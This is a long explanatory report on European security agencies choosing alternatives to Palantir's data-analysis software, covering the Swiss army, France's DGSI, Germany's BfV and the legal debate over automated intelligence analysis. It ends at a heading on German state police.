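
In 2022 the Swiss army cancelled a planned test because its experts had found that the software could not run entirely on army infrastructure, according to Cybernews' *Swiss army rejects collaboration with Palantir 5 times*. Baden-Württemberg's police rely on running the software entirely on their own infrastructure as a safeguard. Their product or version may differ, but any buyer has good reason to test whether the software can do this before signing.

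In June 2024 Palantir's Louis Mosley approached the Swiss army chief, Thomas Süssli, at a security conference in Asia. He offered a live demonstration and mentioned a tool that measures how many military units are available for deployment. The army staff then examined whether the army could use Palantir's products. In early December they gave Süssli a report of about 20 pages, which Republik obtained.

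The staff called the software's capabilities impressive. They objected mainly that they could not tell who would have access to data shared with Palantir. They wrote that Palantir, as a US company, might allow the American government and intelligence services to see sensitive data. (The CLOUD Act is one legal route for such access.) They also warned that the software would make the army more dependent on an American supplier, and that Switzerland could lose control of its data and some of its national sovereignty.

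The staff also had ethical objections. They feared that large-scale analysis would intrude on privacy and that some people might come under suspicion merely because of statistical correlations. They recommended that the army consider alternatives and do without Palantir.

Republik's account of the report mentions neither the price of the software nor any reliance on Palantir's engineers. The passage it quotes about US access is also more cautious than the fackel article, which says no technical measure could rule out a leak. The staff wrote that such access was possible, and the defence ministry later described the wording as a precautionary assessment of risk. The staff had not discovered a leak, but the possibility of one may be enough reason for an army to choose another product while it still can.

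An unnamed person in the army told Republik that the political damage from buying Palantir would far outweigh the benefit, and that better tools existed for assessing a military situation.

Palantir rejects the security argument. *Warum Palantir zum Risiko für die Schweiz wird* (Fichter, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a meeting between the reporters and two Palantir managers in Zurich in October 2025. The managers said the fear that data could flow to the United States was unfounded, because customers always keep full control of their data and of the analyses built on them. One of them, Alec McShane, admitted that Palantir had offered its products to various Swiss bodies without success, but private companies such as Swiss Re, Novartis and the media group Ringier are customers.

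In October 2026, a second investigation by Republik and WAV found that the army had considered working with Palantir five times and decided against it each time, in three cases because the army would have lacked control over its data. Swissinfo's *Swiss army rejected US tech firm Palantir on five occasions* adds that the defence ministry has not ruled out working with Palantir. The Green Party has submitted a parliamentary initiative that would ban contracts with foreign providers of such services. Palantir replied that the army had never formally evaluated its software. That may be true even if the refusals happened as described, because the 2024 report examined Palantir's tools in general and the army had cancelled the 2022 test.

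### Palantir's lawsuit against Republik

Palantir complained of "significant inaccuracies" in the two articles of December 2025, according to heise online's *Palantir vs. the "Republik"*. It used the Swiss right of reply instead of suing for defamation. This right lets a person or company respond when a periodical publishes factual claims that directly affect them. The reply must be short and answer those claims with facts. The publisher can refuse a reply that is obviously wrong, so a court can order a magazine to print one without deciding which side is right.

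The company wanted Republik to print replies to 23 passages, eleven in the first article and twelve in the second, but Republik refused. On 19 January 2026 Palantir and its Swiss subsidiary went to the Commercial Court in Zurich, which rejected 22 of the 23 on 4 June.

The Handelsgericht des Kantons Zürich's *Urteil vom 4. Juni 2026* (2026) goes through the passages one by one. Some, such as the phrase "large sales campaign", were opinions, and the right of reply covers only facts. One described raids by the US immigration agency ICE and did not directly concern Palantir. In many cases Palantir's text added favourable information about the company without contradicting the article.

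The court also objected to the reply about the army report because Palantir had not challenged any of the criticisms that Republik quoted from the report or claimed that the staff reached a different conclusion. It also noted that Palantir did not dispute having tried for seven years to win Swiss federal authorities as customers without getting a contract.

Palantir won on one passage, in which Republik had written that Foundry was originally developed for US counterinsurgency in Afghanistan and Iraq. Palantir wanted to reply that it had built Foundry as a general product for commercial customers. Republik could not show that this claim was obviously false, so the court ordered it to publish the reply under the article.

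*„Die Republik“ setzt sich gegen Palantir durch* (netzpolitik.org, 2026) overstates the court's findings by reporting that the judges found Republik's account of the facts largely correct. The points Palantir left undisputed do support that account, but a company in such a case does not need to contest every detail.

The court charged Palantir 95% of the 9,000 francs in court fees and ordered it to pay Republik 9,900 francs towards its legal costs. Palantir had 30 days to appeal but has accepted the ruling, according to Swissinfo. The sums are trivial for Palantir, and the publicity probably did more harm. Techdirt's *Palantir Sues Swiss Magazine For Accurately Reporting* (2026) had predicted that suing a small magazine would win its articles many more readers. The findings had already reached Britain, where MPs called for tougher checks on Palantir's contracts in December 2025 (Abdullahi,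 2025, *UK Government Urged to Review Palantir Contracts After Swiss Security Report*).

### A practical complaint and a security objection

Official documents support the dates and payments at Europol, the secrecy of its files and the outcome of the lawsuit, but Europol's reasons for leaving Palantir rest on press accounts and on the single released record that mentions legal action. The evidence for the Swiss army's reasoning is Republik's quotations, which Palantir did not dispute in court. The cancelled 2022 test and the count of five refusals rest on press accounts alone.

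Unlike the Swiss army, Europol had to give up a working system. It did so after four years, which shows that an agency can overcome lock-in, but it had limited the software to terrorism cases and special staff. A police force with thousands of users across all kinds of crime faces a much larger task.

Palantir could fix the technical faults that concerned Europol, and Gotham may have improved since 2021. Better features would not have changed the Swiss army staff's conclusion, because they were already impressed by the software. Their main objection was that Palantir is an American company and that they did not know who could access the data.

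## France's domestic intelligence service chooses ChapsVision

France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, has used Palantir's Gotham since 2016. On 16 June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the service would replace it with ArgonOS, a data analysis platform from the French company ChapsVision. Like Europol in 2021, the DGSI has to give up a system its analysts already use. Palantir's contract runs until 2028, so the service will have both suppliers for some time.

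### A temporary purchase in 2016

After the 2015 attacks, French services realised how slowly they shared and connected information held in separate systems. The DGSI chose Gotham at the end of 2016 because it found no French product that could do the job, according to Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026).

Céline Berthon, who heads the DGSI, told a closed hearing of the National Assembly's defence committee on 3 June 2026 why the service had bought a Palantir tool. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2026) records the hearing. Berthon said the service had suddenly needed to process very large amounts of data. The director at the time looked at the available products, and Palantir's tool met the need. She said the DGSI bought it under strict conditions, kept control of the data, and regarded the tool as temporary from the start, intending to look for a French or European one.

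Laurent Nuñez, then head of the DGSI, said in 2018 that he wanted to help develop a French or European product. Berthon says the search began in 2019, when nothing suitable existed in France or Europe. Nuñez, who wanted to end the contract years ago, now answers to parliament for it as interior minister.

### Why the French replacement took so long

The DGSI's replacement programme is called OTDH, from the French for "tool for processing heterogeneous data", meaning data in many forms, such as text, images, sound and location records. The programme is an innovation partnership, an EU procurement procedure for products not yet on the market. The authority pays several firms to develop the product, drops weaker candidates between phases, and can then buy the result without a new tender. This suited the DGSI's problem, but it is slow because the firms have to build something before anyone can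 judge it.

ChapsVision (2026) dates the call for tenders to 2021, but the left-wing deputy Aurélien Saintoul dates it to 2022 in a question to the interior minister, *Renouvellement du contrat de la DGSI à Palantir* (2026). Nine candidates entered, according to Theatrum Belli's *La DGSI quitte Palantir pour ChapsVision et sa plateforme ArgonOS*, and in 2023 the DGSI kept three of them: ChapsVision, the software firm Blueway, and Athea.

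Athea is a joint venture of two of France's largest technology groups, Atos and Thales, and has also worked on the French army's Artemis system. Athea reportedly failed to meet the programme's goals in time, and the DGSI dropped it. ChapsVision and Blueway went on to the next phase.

The DGSI split the work into two lots. Lot 1 covers data preparation, from connectors to cleaning. Lot 2 covers the model of objects and links, the security rules, and the screens that analysts use. ChapsVision won lot 1 at the end of 2024 and lot 2 in June 2026. In the eighteen months between, the DGSI had a French supplier for preparing data but none for analysing it, so it could not have switched Gotham off.

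On 15 December 2025, during this gap, Palantir (2025) announced that the DGSI had renewed its contract for three years. The contract covers the software and the services needed to install, integrate and support it. Palantir described the renewal as part of an effort to support the "transition towards French autonomy", so even the supplier presented it as interim. Saintoul counts it as the third renewal. If the earlier contracts also lasted three years, the first two renewals were in 2019 and 2022.

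At the June hearing, Saintoul asked Berthon why the DGSI had stayed with Palantir when Nuñez had wanted to stop using it and Germany's domestic intelligence service had just picked ChapsVision. She replied that the French product was still in development and that the DGSI could not risk a break in its ability to process information. It had therefore renewed its Palantir contract for a limited time, until the new tool was ready.

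Her account fits the dates of the two lots but leaves open whether the DGSI could have started earlier. The service used Gotham for two or three years before it began looking for a replacement, and took another two or three to open a tender. Those years make up about half of the delay, and none of the candidates was responsible for them.

### The announcement of June 2026 and Palantir's reply

Lecornu made his announcement in a video about state investment in artificial intelligence, on the eve of VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. He also promised €655 million for AI and a shared chatbot for public employees. *DGSI drops Palantir for French firm, says Sébastien Lecornu* (Molle, 2026) reports that he wanted "genuine autonomy" for France in digital technology.

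Lecornu said he did not want to depend on the goodwill of partners who could cut off supply, according to Le Grand Continent's *Qu’est-ce que ChapsVision, l’entreprise française retenue par Paris pour remplacer Palantir ?* (2026). Four days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its newest models. The order gave him a recent example, but it cannot have caused the change of supplier, since the competition had been running for at least four years.

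Palantir replied the same day that its contract "remains fully in force". Lecornu's office then said that the DGSI would keep using Palantir's tools until it had integrated ChapsVision's, to avoid a gap in its capabilities. Landauro reported both statements for Reuters in *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*. Intelligence Online's *Palantir vs. French PM* (2026) called the exchange a public relations war that ignored the practical difficulties.

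Lecornu announced who would supply the next system, while Palantir was defending its contract for the current one. Neither statement shows that France cancelled the contract, although several outlets reported this in their headlines, including SOFX in *France Cuts DGSI’s Palantir Contract Six Months After Renewal, Selects ChapsVision* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the DGSI could end the contract before 2028.

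Little is known about the cost either. Tech.eu's *“We are a very different company to Palantir,” says “discreet” French replacement* (2026) puts ChapsVision's DGSI deal at around €10 million. Theatrum Belli gives an estimated cost of about €40 million for the OTDH programme, which may include money for candidates who lost. The analyst estimated Palantir's contract at $100 million or more. These sums probably cover different periods and services, so they are weak evidence that the French product costs a tenth as much.

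### Running two systems side by side

Silvano Sansoni, ChapsVision's managing director, told Tech.eu in July that moving the DGSI's complex systems could take 12 to 18 months. Lecornu's office expected one to three years, according to SOFX, and Landauro wrote of several years. If the work began in autumn 2026 and took as long as Sansoni estimated, it would finish between late 2027 and spring 2028, before Palantir's contract ends. If it took three years, the contract would end first, and the DGSI would have to ask Palantir for a fourth renewal or a shorter extension.

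The DGSI will run the old and new systems in parallel during the transition to avoid failures, according to ITnews's *Франция пытается заменить Palantir на национальное решение в сфере разведданных*, a Ukrainian summary of Intelligence Online's reporting. The French government has not described how the DGSI will do this.

Technicians first connect ArgonOS to the same sources as Gotham. From then on, every new phone record or report has to reach both platforms. Technicians also have to copy the access rules, so that an analyst who isn't allowed to open a file in Gotham can't find it in ArgonOS. When the law requires the service to delete a record, it has to be deleted from both.

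The next job is to compare the two systems' results, which analysts can do by repeating searches from closed cases, where they already know which links mattered. Suppose Gotham connects Anna Berger, the burglary witness in the invented example, to a grey van, and ArgonOS does not. The accident register may be missing from the new system, the cleaning rule for phone numbers may differ, or a permission may hide the record. Each problem needs a different fix. If the new system finds a link that the old one missed, the analysts have to work out whether it is real.

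A less noticeable problem is that corrections made in one system don't carry over to the other. If an analyst separates two records in Gotham after discovering that a phone company reassigned Berger's number, the false link remains in ArgonOS until somebody separates them there too. After a few months, the two systems hold slightly different information about the same people. To prevent that, an organisation usually names one system as authoritative for each case. It might open all new investigations in the new system and leave old ones in the old system until they close.

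During the move, the DGSI has to pay for two licences, two sets of servers and two groups of engineers with security clearance. Its analysts have to spend time learning a new tool while still watching for attacks. The DGSI also depends on Palantir's help until the last case has moved, because Palantir maintains the system that the service has to fall back on.

Since June, most of the visible activity has been commercial. On 18 August ChapsVision announced a partnership with NORAD A/S, a Danish defence supplier. Later that month Intelligence Online's *ChapsVision met la gomme pour déloger Palantir du Danemark* (2026) reported a growing sales effort in Denmark. On 31 August Journal du Net wrote that the software was still to be installed at the DGSI in the coming months, and that other public bodies would follow at their own pace. ChapsVision's head has since mentioned 2028 as the date for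 the switch. Emmanuel Macron's presidency ends in May 2027, so the next government will probably have to complete the switch.

### What ArgonOS does

ArgonOS follows the same basic steps as Palantir's software. Most details about it come from ChapsVision or interviews with its managers, so they describe what the product is supposed to do rather than how well it works.

The platform takes in call recordings, satellite images, live video from surveillance cameras, GPS coordinates, documents, emails and the contents of phones, according to Journal du Net. ChapsVision's *Argonos Data & AI Platform for critical business decisions* advertises more than 200 ready-made connectors and also lists business software, sensors and open sources, such as public websites and social media posts.

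Much of this material is not searchable in its raw form. Software must first transcribe a recorded phone call, then translate the text if the speakers use Arabic or Russian. Another program picks out the names, places, dates and phone numbers, a step called entity extraction. ChapsVision says its software handles more than 60 languages. The transcription and translation come from Systran, a translation software company it bought.

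Differences in language also make duplicates harder to find. A name in Arabic script can have half a dozen spellings in Latin letters, so one man may appear in the files as several people. ChapsVision has published no error rates for matching such records, and the rates would depend heavily on the customer's data.

The cleaned data go into a knowledge graph, ChapsVision's term for the model of objects and links that Palantir calls the Ontology. Eric Bourry, who is in charge of innovation at the company, told Journal du Net that the graph connects events that seem unrelated. It can link two people who have never contacted each other directly. Intelligence services use such software mainly to find these indirect links. Mistakes also do the most harm here, because a link through a taxi firm or a large family may mean nothing.

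Search comes from Sinequa, another company that ChapsVision bought. Sinequa's program can search by meaning as well as by exact words, so a query about a rented van can find a message about hiring a lorry. Analysts can also ask questions in ordinary language. The platform then searches the customer's files and passes the best matches to a language model, which writes an answer from them (retrieval-augmented generation). This makes invented answers less likely, but analysts still need to open and check the passages. The search must also enforce access rights, or the model could summarise a file for someone who is not allowed to read it.

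Access can depend on a user's role, such as terrorism analyst, or on attributes such as a clearance level or a case number. The platform records what each user does. It runs in a private cloud, on a customer's own servers, or on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. Staff have to check updates and carry them into an air-gapped network by hand, which is tedious, but the isolation prevents a remote shutdown and blocks most ways data could leak.

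The known users of ArgonOS are mostly private. ChapsVision says that they include drug companies, financial institutions and industrial groups in Europe and the United States. According to Laurence in *Pourquoi la DGSI choisit ChapsVision pour remplacer Palantir*, French public bodies also use the company's software for purposes such as fighting fraud and money laundering, but this refers to ChapsVision's software in general, which includes many products besides ArgonOS. Journal du Net calls the platform mature, which is hard to reconcile with the ChapsVision head's admission that no European agency uses it yet. The private customers are relevant experience, since a bank looking for suspicious payments needs link analysis, but they do not show how the platform handles ten years of secret files in a dozen languages.

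### ArgonOS and Gotham, function by function

No public test has run ArgonOS and Gotham on the same data. The DGSI has presumably tested the candidates for its programme, and ChapsVision says it won on performance, security and the ability to work with other systems. But the service has not published the results, and they would mainly compare ChapsVision with its French rivals.

| Function | ArgonOS | Gotham | What can be compared |
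|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in data | More than 200 connectors; text, sound, images, video, location | Links data from many police and intelligence databases | Both do it; no public figures for speed or volume on the same data |
| Link analysis | Knowledge graph | Objects and links in the Ontology | Same principle; only Gotham has years of use in intelligence |
| Search | By exact words and by meaning, with Sinequa | Results in seconds, according to reports on German police | No evidence on which finds more |
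| Speech and translation | Systran, more than 60 languages | No comparable public figures | No evidence |
| Language models | Questions in ordinary words; answers drawn from the customer's files | Palantir's platforms can also connect to language models | No evidence on accuracy |
| Access rules and logs | By role and attribute, with a record of each action | By project and role, with logs | Similar on paper |
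| Customer's own servers | Offered, including air-gapped networks | In use by German police; the Swiss army found limits in 2022 | Gotham has a record in police use; ArgonOS has none in a European intelligence agency |

On paper, ArgonOS covers the main functions, and its language tools may be a strength. The DGSI will learn how well it works in practice while it runs both products in parallel. This will probably be the first long comparison of the two by people who know Gotham well. Other governments would benefit from the findings, but the DGSI has good reasons to keep them secret.

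### ChapsVision as a company

Olivier Dellenbach, an engineer who had founded the software companies NAT Systèmes and eFront, started ChapsVision in 2019. The company has about 1,100 employees, including 450 engineers in research and development, and annual revenue close to €200 million. Le Grand Continent puts its 2024 revenue at €157 million, compared with $2.9 billion for Palantir. The gap has widened since then, and Palantir expects revenue of more than $8 billion in 2026, roughly 35 times ChapsVision's.

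Governments provide about 45% of ChapsVision's revenue, Sansoni told Tech.eu, and companies such as Pfizer, Boeing and Exxon Mobil provide the rest. About 65% of its customers are in France and 20% in the United States. Sansoni described the DGSI as the "front client" of a contract that is open to the whole French state. Ministries are due to get access from 2028, according to Le Grand Continent. French agencies disagree about how to divide the budget, according to ITnews, which could slow the wider rollout even if the software works.

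The company grew by buying others and had made 29 acquisitions by July 2026. Besides Systran and Sinequa, they include Deveryware, which locates phones and helps with lawful interception; Elektron, which supplies interception services to the justice ministry; and Owlint, which searches open sources. Others have little to do with intelligence, such as Coheris, which makes customer management software, and the marketing tool NP6.

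ChapsVision says that all its shareholders are European. Its backers include the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the investment firms Tikehau, Jolt Capital and Geneo. Tech.eu reports that it has raised around €275 million, while the company says it has raised more than €350 million. Investment firms raise money from many sources, so some of the money behind these shareholders may come from outside Europe. Who controls the company's decisions matters more, and there is no sign of foreign control.

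Ownership could change, however, because Sansoni wants to list the company on a stock exchange by 2030, which would let investors anywhere buy shares. Berthon told the defence committee that French law lets the authorities block harmful investments in sensitive companies, and that the DGSI helps identify investors acting as fronts for others.

Foreign components are harder to assess. Tech.eu notes that ChapsVision does not provide its own AI models, and the product page does not identify the language models that ArgonOS uses. A customer that connected to an American model over the internet would bring back some of the dependence it wanted to escape, as the Anthropic episode showed. Running a model on the customer's own servers would avoid this. ChapsVision also operates in the United States, which Sansoni calls a key market, so it is not entirely beyond the reach of US data orders.

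ChapsVision has also set up an ethics committee under Jean-David Levitte, a former French ambassador. According to Sansoni, it can veto a contract or stop a project already under way if the country or the intended use raises concerns about civil liberties. This may reassure voters who dislike Palantir's work for the US immigration authorities, but it also creates a risk for government customers, because ChapsVision could withdraw its service on ethical grounds.

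### Can a group of acquired firms match one platform?

*Rehab ?* (2026), an article in the French customer service trade magazine En-Contact, was sceptical of ChapsVision the day after Lecornu's announcement. It said ChapsVision had raised money and bought companies with good client lists, but had won few large new customers. It also said that in many fields the companies ChapsVision bought were not the best performers. It called Coheris somewhat dated and NP6 less agile than its competitors.

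These examples come from marketing and call centres, the magazine's own field, and reveal little about Systran's translations or Sinequa's search. The more serious doubt is about how the parts fit together. Each acquired product came with its own data storage, user accounts and update schedule. If an officer loses the right to see a file, the graph, the search index, the translation store and the map all have to apply the change at once. If one of them lags by an hour, the officer can still read the file there. Palantir has had two decades to work on such problems in its own software.

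Sansoni told Tech.eu that ChapsVision hopes to integrate its businesses fully by 2027, the year in which he estimates much of the DGSI's migration would take place. The DGSI would then be moving its data to ChapsVision's platform while the company is still integrating its businesses. That work is also unlikely to end in 2027, because ChapsVision wants to add €800 million in revenue by 2030, three quarters of it through further acquisitions, and each acquisition brings another product to integrate or keep separate.

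ChapsVision's managers say the company should not be judged by comparison with Palantir. Sansoni says it is a different company with different values, and that being younger has helped it build more modern technology with very strong security. The company presents its separate modules as an advantage because customers can take the ones they need and keep software they already have. Bourry adds that the state wanted a tool for all its services, not only a substitute for Palantir.

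The argument about youth is weak because ChapsVision, though young, bought many of its products from older firms and advertises more than 30 years of experience with its mapping software. The argument about modules is better because a customer who can replace just the translation or search component is less locked in than one who has to replace everything. This works only if the connections between the modules are well documented and the customer's staff understand them. The DGSI should insist on both before it moves its files.

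The strongest evidence for ChapsVision is that it won both lots of a competition that lasted about five years, against a venture of two much larger groups. The DGSI was a demanding judge, with good reason to avoid a product that would fail in a terrorism investigation. But it also wanted a French or European product and had few candidates left by the end. The result shows that ChapsVision's ArgonOS was the best of those on offer, and probably good enough to continue with.

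Staffing may be a bigger constraint than the software. En-Contact points out that Palantir supplies teams of engineers as well as tools, and that few European firms can do the same. ChapsVision's 450 engineers have to maintain and integrate the products of 29 acquired companies while supporting the DGSI's migration, a German intelligence service and, from 2028, French ministries. If several of these customers have problems at the same time, the DGSI will need a firm promise that its system comes first.

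## Germany's domestic intelligence service chooses ChapsVision

In May 2026, a month before the French prime minister's announcement, German journalists revealed that Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), had also chosen ArgonOS. The BfV monitors extremists, terrorists and foreign spies, but cannot arrest anyone. Unlike the DGSI, it apparently has no Palantir system to replace. Its main difficulty is that current law does not clearly allow it to use all the functions of such software.

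### What the BfV bought

Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Cybersicherheit* first reported the choice on 13 May, after joint research with the public broadcasters NDR and WDR. People at the BfV said that the service had successfully tested the software and that it was ready for use, for example against terrorism and espionage. The service had not yet decided which data ArgonOS would be allowed to search. According to the newspaper, the BfV was the first federal security agency to choose a European alternative to Palantir.

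Almost nothing has been officially confirmed. A BfV spokesperson told the newspaper only that the service regularly looks at firms and products on the market, and ChapsVision declined to comment. The interior ministry, which oversees the BfV, told DW that the service does not discuss operational matters and that it has "no focus on a particular manufacturer" (*German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software*, 2026).

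Members of parliament from the Left party then asked the government a 21-part question about the price, the tender, the data sources, the servers and the people who would maintain the software. The answer, Bundesregierung's *Softwareankauf durch das Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz* (2026), came on 8 July. The government refused to disclose any of this, even in classified form, because the names of firms and products would reveal too much about how the BfV works.

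The contract's price is unknown. Intelligence Online's *ChapsVision signe à Berlin* (2026) calls the contract well funded but gives no figure. It is also unclear which company signed it. ChapsVision works in Germany with the IT company rola Security Solutions, according to the trade blog Dr. Web's *BfV wählt ArgonOS statt Palantir* (2026), and the Left party asked whether the BfV had bought the software from rola, ChapsVision or both. If rola is involved, its staff may handle repairs to the system.

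The BfV's other options are just as unclear. Theatrum Belli's *Berlin se détourne de Palantir* reports that the service turned down a bid from Palantir, but the German investigation it cites describes a test and a purchase. The government would not say whether there had been a tender, so the BfV may have rejected Palantir without asking it for an offer.

### Whether the BfV had used Palantir before

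The public evidence suggests that the BfV never used Palantir's software and simply chose ChapsVision over it. Some accounts make the decision sound like a replacement. Clara Bünger, the Left's spokesperson on home affairs, spoke of "swapping Palantir for ChapsVision".

taz's *Geheimdienst wählt Software-Alternative* reported that the service "will not" use Palantir, which implies that it had not done so until then. Süddeutsche Zeitung named only state police forces as users. So did members of parliament in April, when they asked about a possible use of Gotham by the intelligence services in Deutscher Bundestag's *Möglicher Einsatz der Datenanalyse-Software Palantir „Gotham“ durch deutsche Nachrichtendienste*. In May the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, was still refusing to rule out Palantir for federal agencies, so the debate was about a first purchase. A secret trial remains possible,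 since the government does not disclose the BfV's tools, but none of these reports mentions one.

The BfV avoids the hardest part of the DGSI's task because it has no cases to transfer from Gotham and no Palantir contract to wait out. The drawback is that its staff cannot compare the two products from their own work.

The BfV also had little outside experience to rely on. In May, ChapsVision had won only the DGSI's data preparation lot, although Süddeutsche Zeitung wrote that the DGSI was already using the company's software. The BfV's best evidence was probably its own test, whose results are secret.

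Politics seems to have mattered as well. The BfV's president, Sinan Selen, had argued for European alternatives in December 2025, and the service reportedly wanted to send a signal against dependence on US suppliers, according to heise's *Digital Sovereignty*. That motive is hard to reconcile with the ministry's claim that the manufacturer does not matter. There was also a practical consideration, as taz had heard that some states would resist if federal agencies used Palantir, which could endanger plans to link state police data with federal systems.

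The decision does not bind the rest of the government. In its July answer, the federal government said that no ministry other than the interior ministry currently intended to buy from Palantir, but it would not rule out future purchases and said it would decide case by case.

### What the law allows today

A German security agency needs a legal basis for any serious intrusion into people's rights, and more serious intrusions need a more precise basis. The BfV's current statute sets general rules for how the service handles personal data in files. Section 10 sets out when it may store, change and use such data, section 11 adds limits for minors, and section 12 covers correction and deletion.

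The government calls these rules technology-neutral. It told parliament that data protection law does not bar any filing system that complies with them, but did not say whether ArgonOS complies.

The rules are a reasonable basis for looking up a person in a file, but a much weaker one for software that joins many files and finds people nobody was looking for. Suppose the BfV's file on a suspected foreign agent contains the phone number of Anna Berger, the witness in the earlier example, because he once called her about a flat. A second file, on a protest group, contains a photo of her at a demonstration. An officer who reads only one of these files learns little about her, but software that joins them can present her as a woman who goes to protests and has contact with a foreign agent.

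Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2023 that police data analysis is an intrusion in its own right, even if the police already hold all the data. In *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, the lawyer Görlitz (2026) argues that the same standards largely apply to intelligence services. She works for the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which brought several of the cases behind the reform. In her view, no current law allows the BfV to use or even test a tool like ArgonOS.

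*Neufassung des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2025), a paper by the think tank interface, calls for a clear and constitutional legal basis for automated analysis methods that the intelligence services already use. The BfV and its sister agencies were therefore probably using some automated analysis before ArgonOS arrived.

ArgonOS cannot be used on a large scale until the law changes, according to Antena 3's *Agenția germană de spionaj a refuzat gigantul american Palantir*, a Romanian summary of Politico's reporting. Nobody has said publicly which functions are allowed in the meantime. Translating a lawfully recorded phone call or searching a single file would be the easiest uses to defend.

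### What the reform would add

The government is replacing the statutes of the BfV and the foreign intelligence service, the BND. Associations received a draft of about 700 pages in early July 2026 and had until the middle of the month to comment. Section 37 explicitly allows the BfV to analyse its data automatically, which the draft calls "qualified evaluation". Görlitz welcomes some of the safeguards but considers the July version of the section unconstitutional.

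| Subject | Ministry's draft of July 2026 | Görlitz's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All personal data stored in the BfV's systems | Includes biometric data, phone data and material from bugged homes or hacked devices; no limit to lawfully collected data |
| Methods | Few restrictions | Permits personality profiles and complex assessments of people |
| Artificial intelligence | Allowed, with general rules on discrimination and security | No concrete steps to prevent errors or discrimination |
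| Outside checks | Every two years, by the Independent Control Council | Too rare when a tool is new; scope undefined |
| Internal checks | Spot checks that the software functions properly | No check for misuse or for invented results |

Her most far-reaching objection is about when the BfV may start an analysis. The Constitutional Court allows the police to use the most intrusive methods only once a danger to an especially important interest, such as someone's life, has begun to take shape. Görlitz reads the ruling as excluding artificial intelligence any earlier. But an intelligence service mostly works before that point, watching groups that may never become dangerous. If the police standard applied in full, the BfV could hardly use ArgonOS's AI functions for its ordinary work.

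The usual justification for letting intelligence services start earlier is that they only collect information and leave any action to the police. The reform weakens this justification by letting the BfV intervene covertly in some cases, for instance by making explosives unusable or diverting an attacker's data traffic. Görlitz argues that a service with such powers can no longer claim the lower threshold.

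At the very least, she wants the draft to allow automated analysis only at its highest threat level. The level below applies whenever people commit any offence in pursuit of their aims, so by her reading, putting up stickers or tearing down posters would be enough to reach it.

The draft also favours European suppliers when the BfV uses artificial intelligence. ArgonOS would presumably qualify. Görlitz doubts the rule would exclude non-European suppliers, since a foreign company might satisfy it through a European subsidiary, and Palantir has one in Germany. The rule also does not cover European suppliers that later move abroad. She would prefer mandatory checks of the source code, or of how the software works, before it goes into service and at each update. This would protect the BfV better than a rule about where the supplier is based, although it requires experts the authorities may not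 have.

The Independent Control Council, made up mainly of former judges, would also take over most data protection checks from the federal data protection commissioner. The government says that combining the controls makes them stronger and more efficient. Görlitz replies that the council lacks the technical knowledge and staff to examine complex software. interface had instead recommended letting the commissioner issue binding orders to the services.

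### The bill in December 2026

The cabinet adopted the bill on 12 August, according to Grosswald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures* (2026). When parliament first debated it on 24 September, the bill still covered using artificial intelligence to analyse large amounts of data, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Erste Beratungen im Bundestag über Reform der Nachrichtendienste* (2026). The Bundestag passed an amended version on 13 November by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions. The governing parties voted for it, the far-right AfD and the Left voted against, and most Greens abstained.

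The law is not yet in force. The bill went to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, on 27 November, according to pressecop24's *Nachrichtendienst-Reform* (2026), which cites the parliamentary papers. The Bundesrat has until 18 December to act and had not published a decision by early December. The law is due to take effect on 31 December, and the government has little room for delay because the Constitutional Court has allowed parts of the old BND law to continue only until that day.

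The committee changed the bill shortly before the vote, so some of the details Görlitz criticised may have changed, but the main dispute remains. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, write that the new AI powers rest on a sense of urgency, which the legislature treats as a kind of magic formula that frees it from established legal requirements. They also find it hard to understand why the law restrains the BfV and the BND differently, when in their view the BfV deserves the stricter control.

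Even if the law takes effect on time, the BfV will have to decide which databases ArgonOS may search and who may search them. A court challenge is also likely. The GFF already has constitutional complaints pending against the rules for police data analysis in Hesse and Bavaria. A complaint does not by itself suspend a law, so the BfV could start using the software and later have to switch off some functions.

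### Reactions to a European supplier

Politicians from several parties welcomed the choice. Sebastian Fiedler, home affairs spokesperson of the Social Democrats, said that Palantir must play no role at federal level and that Germany needs European alternatives. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens said there were plenty and accused the authorities of ignoring them for years. He also asked for transparency and independent oversight, because automated analysis intrudes on fundamental rights. His support for the supplier did not extend to the BfV's powers under the intelligence reform. In November he backed the reform for the BND but rejected the part on the BfV, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundestag billigt Reform der Geheimdienste* (2026).

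Marc Henrichmann, who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, was more cautious. He called the purchase a clear signal for European digital sovereignty, but said that ArgonOS had yet to prove it could keep up in the long run and that performance must remain the main criterion. Performance is a sensible test, although the public will probably never see the results. Karp told the tabloid Bild that he did not believe Germany could do without Palantir, and said the company's software was in use on every serious battlefield. Success on a battlefield is weak evidence of how well software would suit a domestic service, which mostly searches files on extremists and spies.

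Civil liberties advocates object to the analysis itself, whoever supplies the software. Bünger called the switch to a French product "false marketing", because an intelligence service would still be automatically merging and scanning huge amounts of data. Görlitz was glad that the BfV had considered digital sovereignty, but told DW that all such tools are black boxes. She warned that people might stay away from a protest or break off contact with someone for fear of ending up in a database.

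Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) add in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* that efficient software can remove delays that protect citizens. An officer who has to ask another department for a file must give a reason, and a colleague can refuse. A search across all files removes that step, whether the supplier is French or American. Strict permissions can restore some of that protection.

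## German police forces: from Palantir to Celonis in North Rhine-Westphalia

Germany's 16 states run most of the country's policing, each with its own force, police law and IT. The federal government has only the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police, which guards borders, railways and airports. A federal decision against Palantir therefore changes little for state police. Four states have bought Palantir's software for their police, and on 24 November 2026 North Rhine-Westphalia became the first of them to choose a replacement.

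### Gotham in four states

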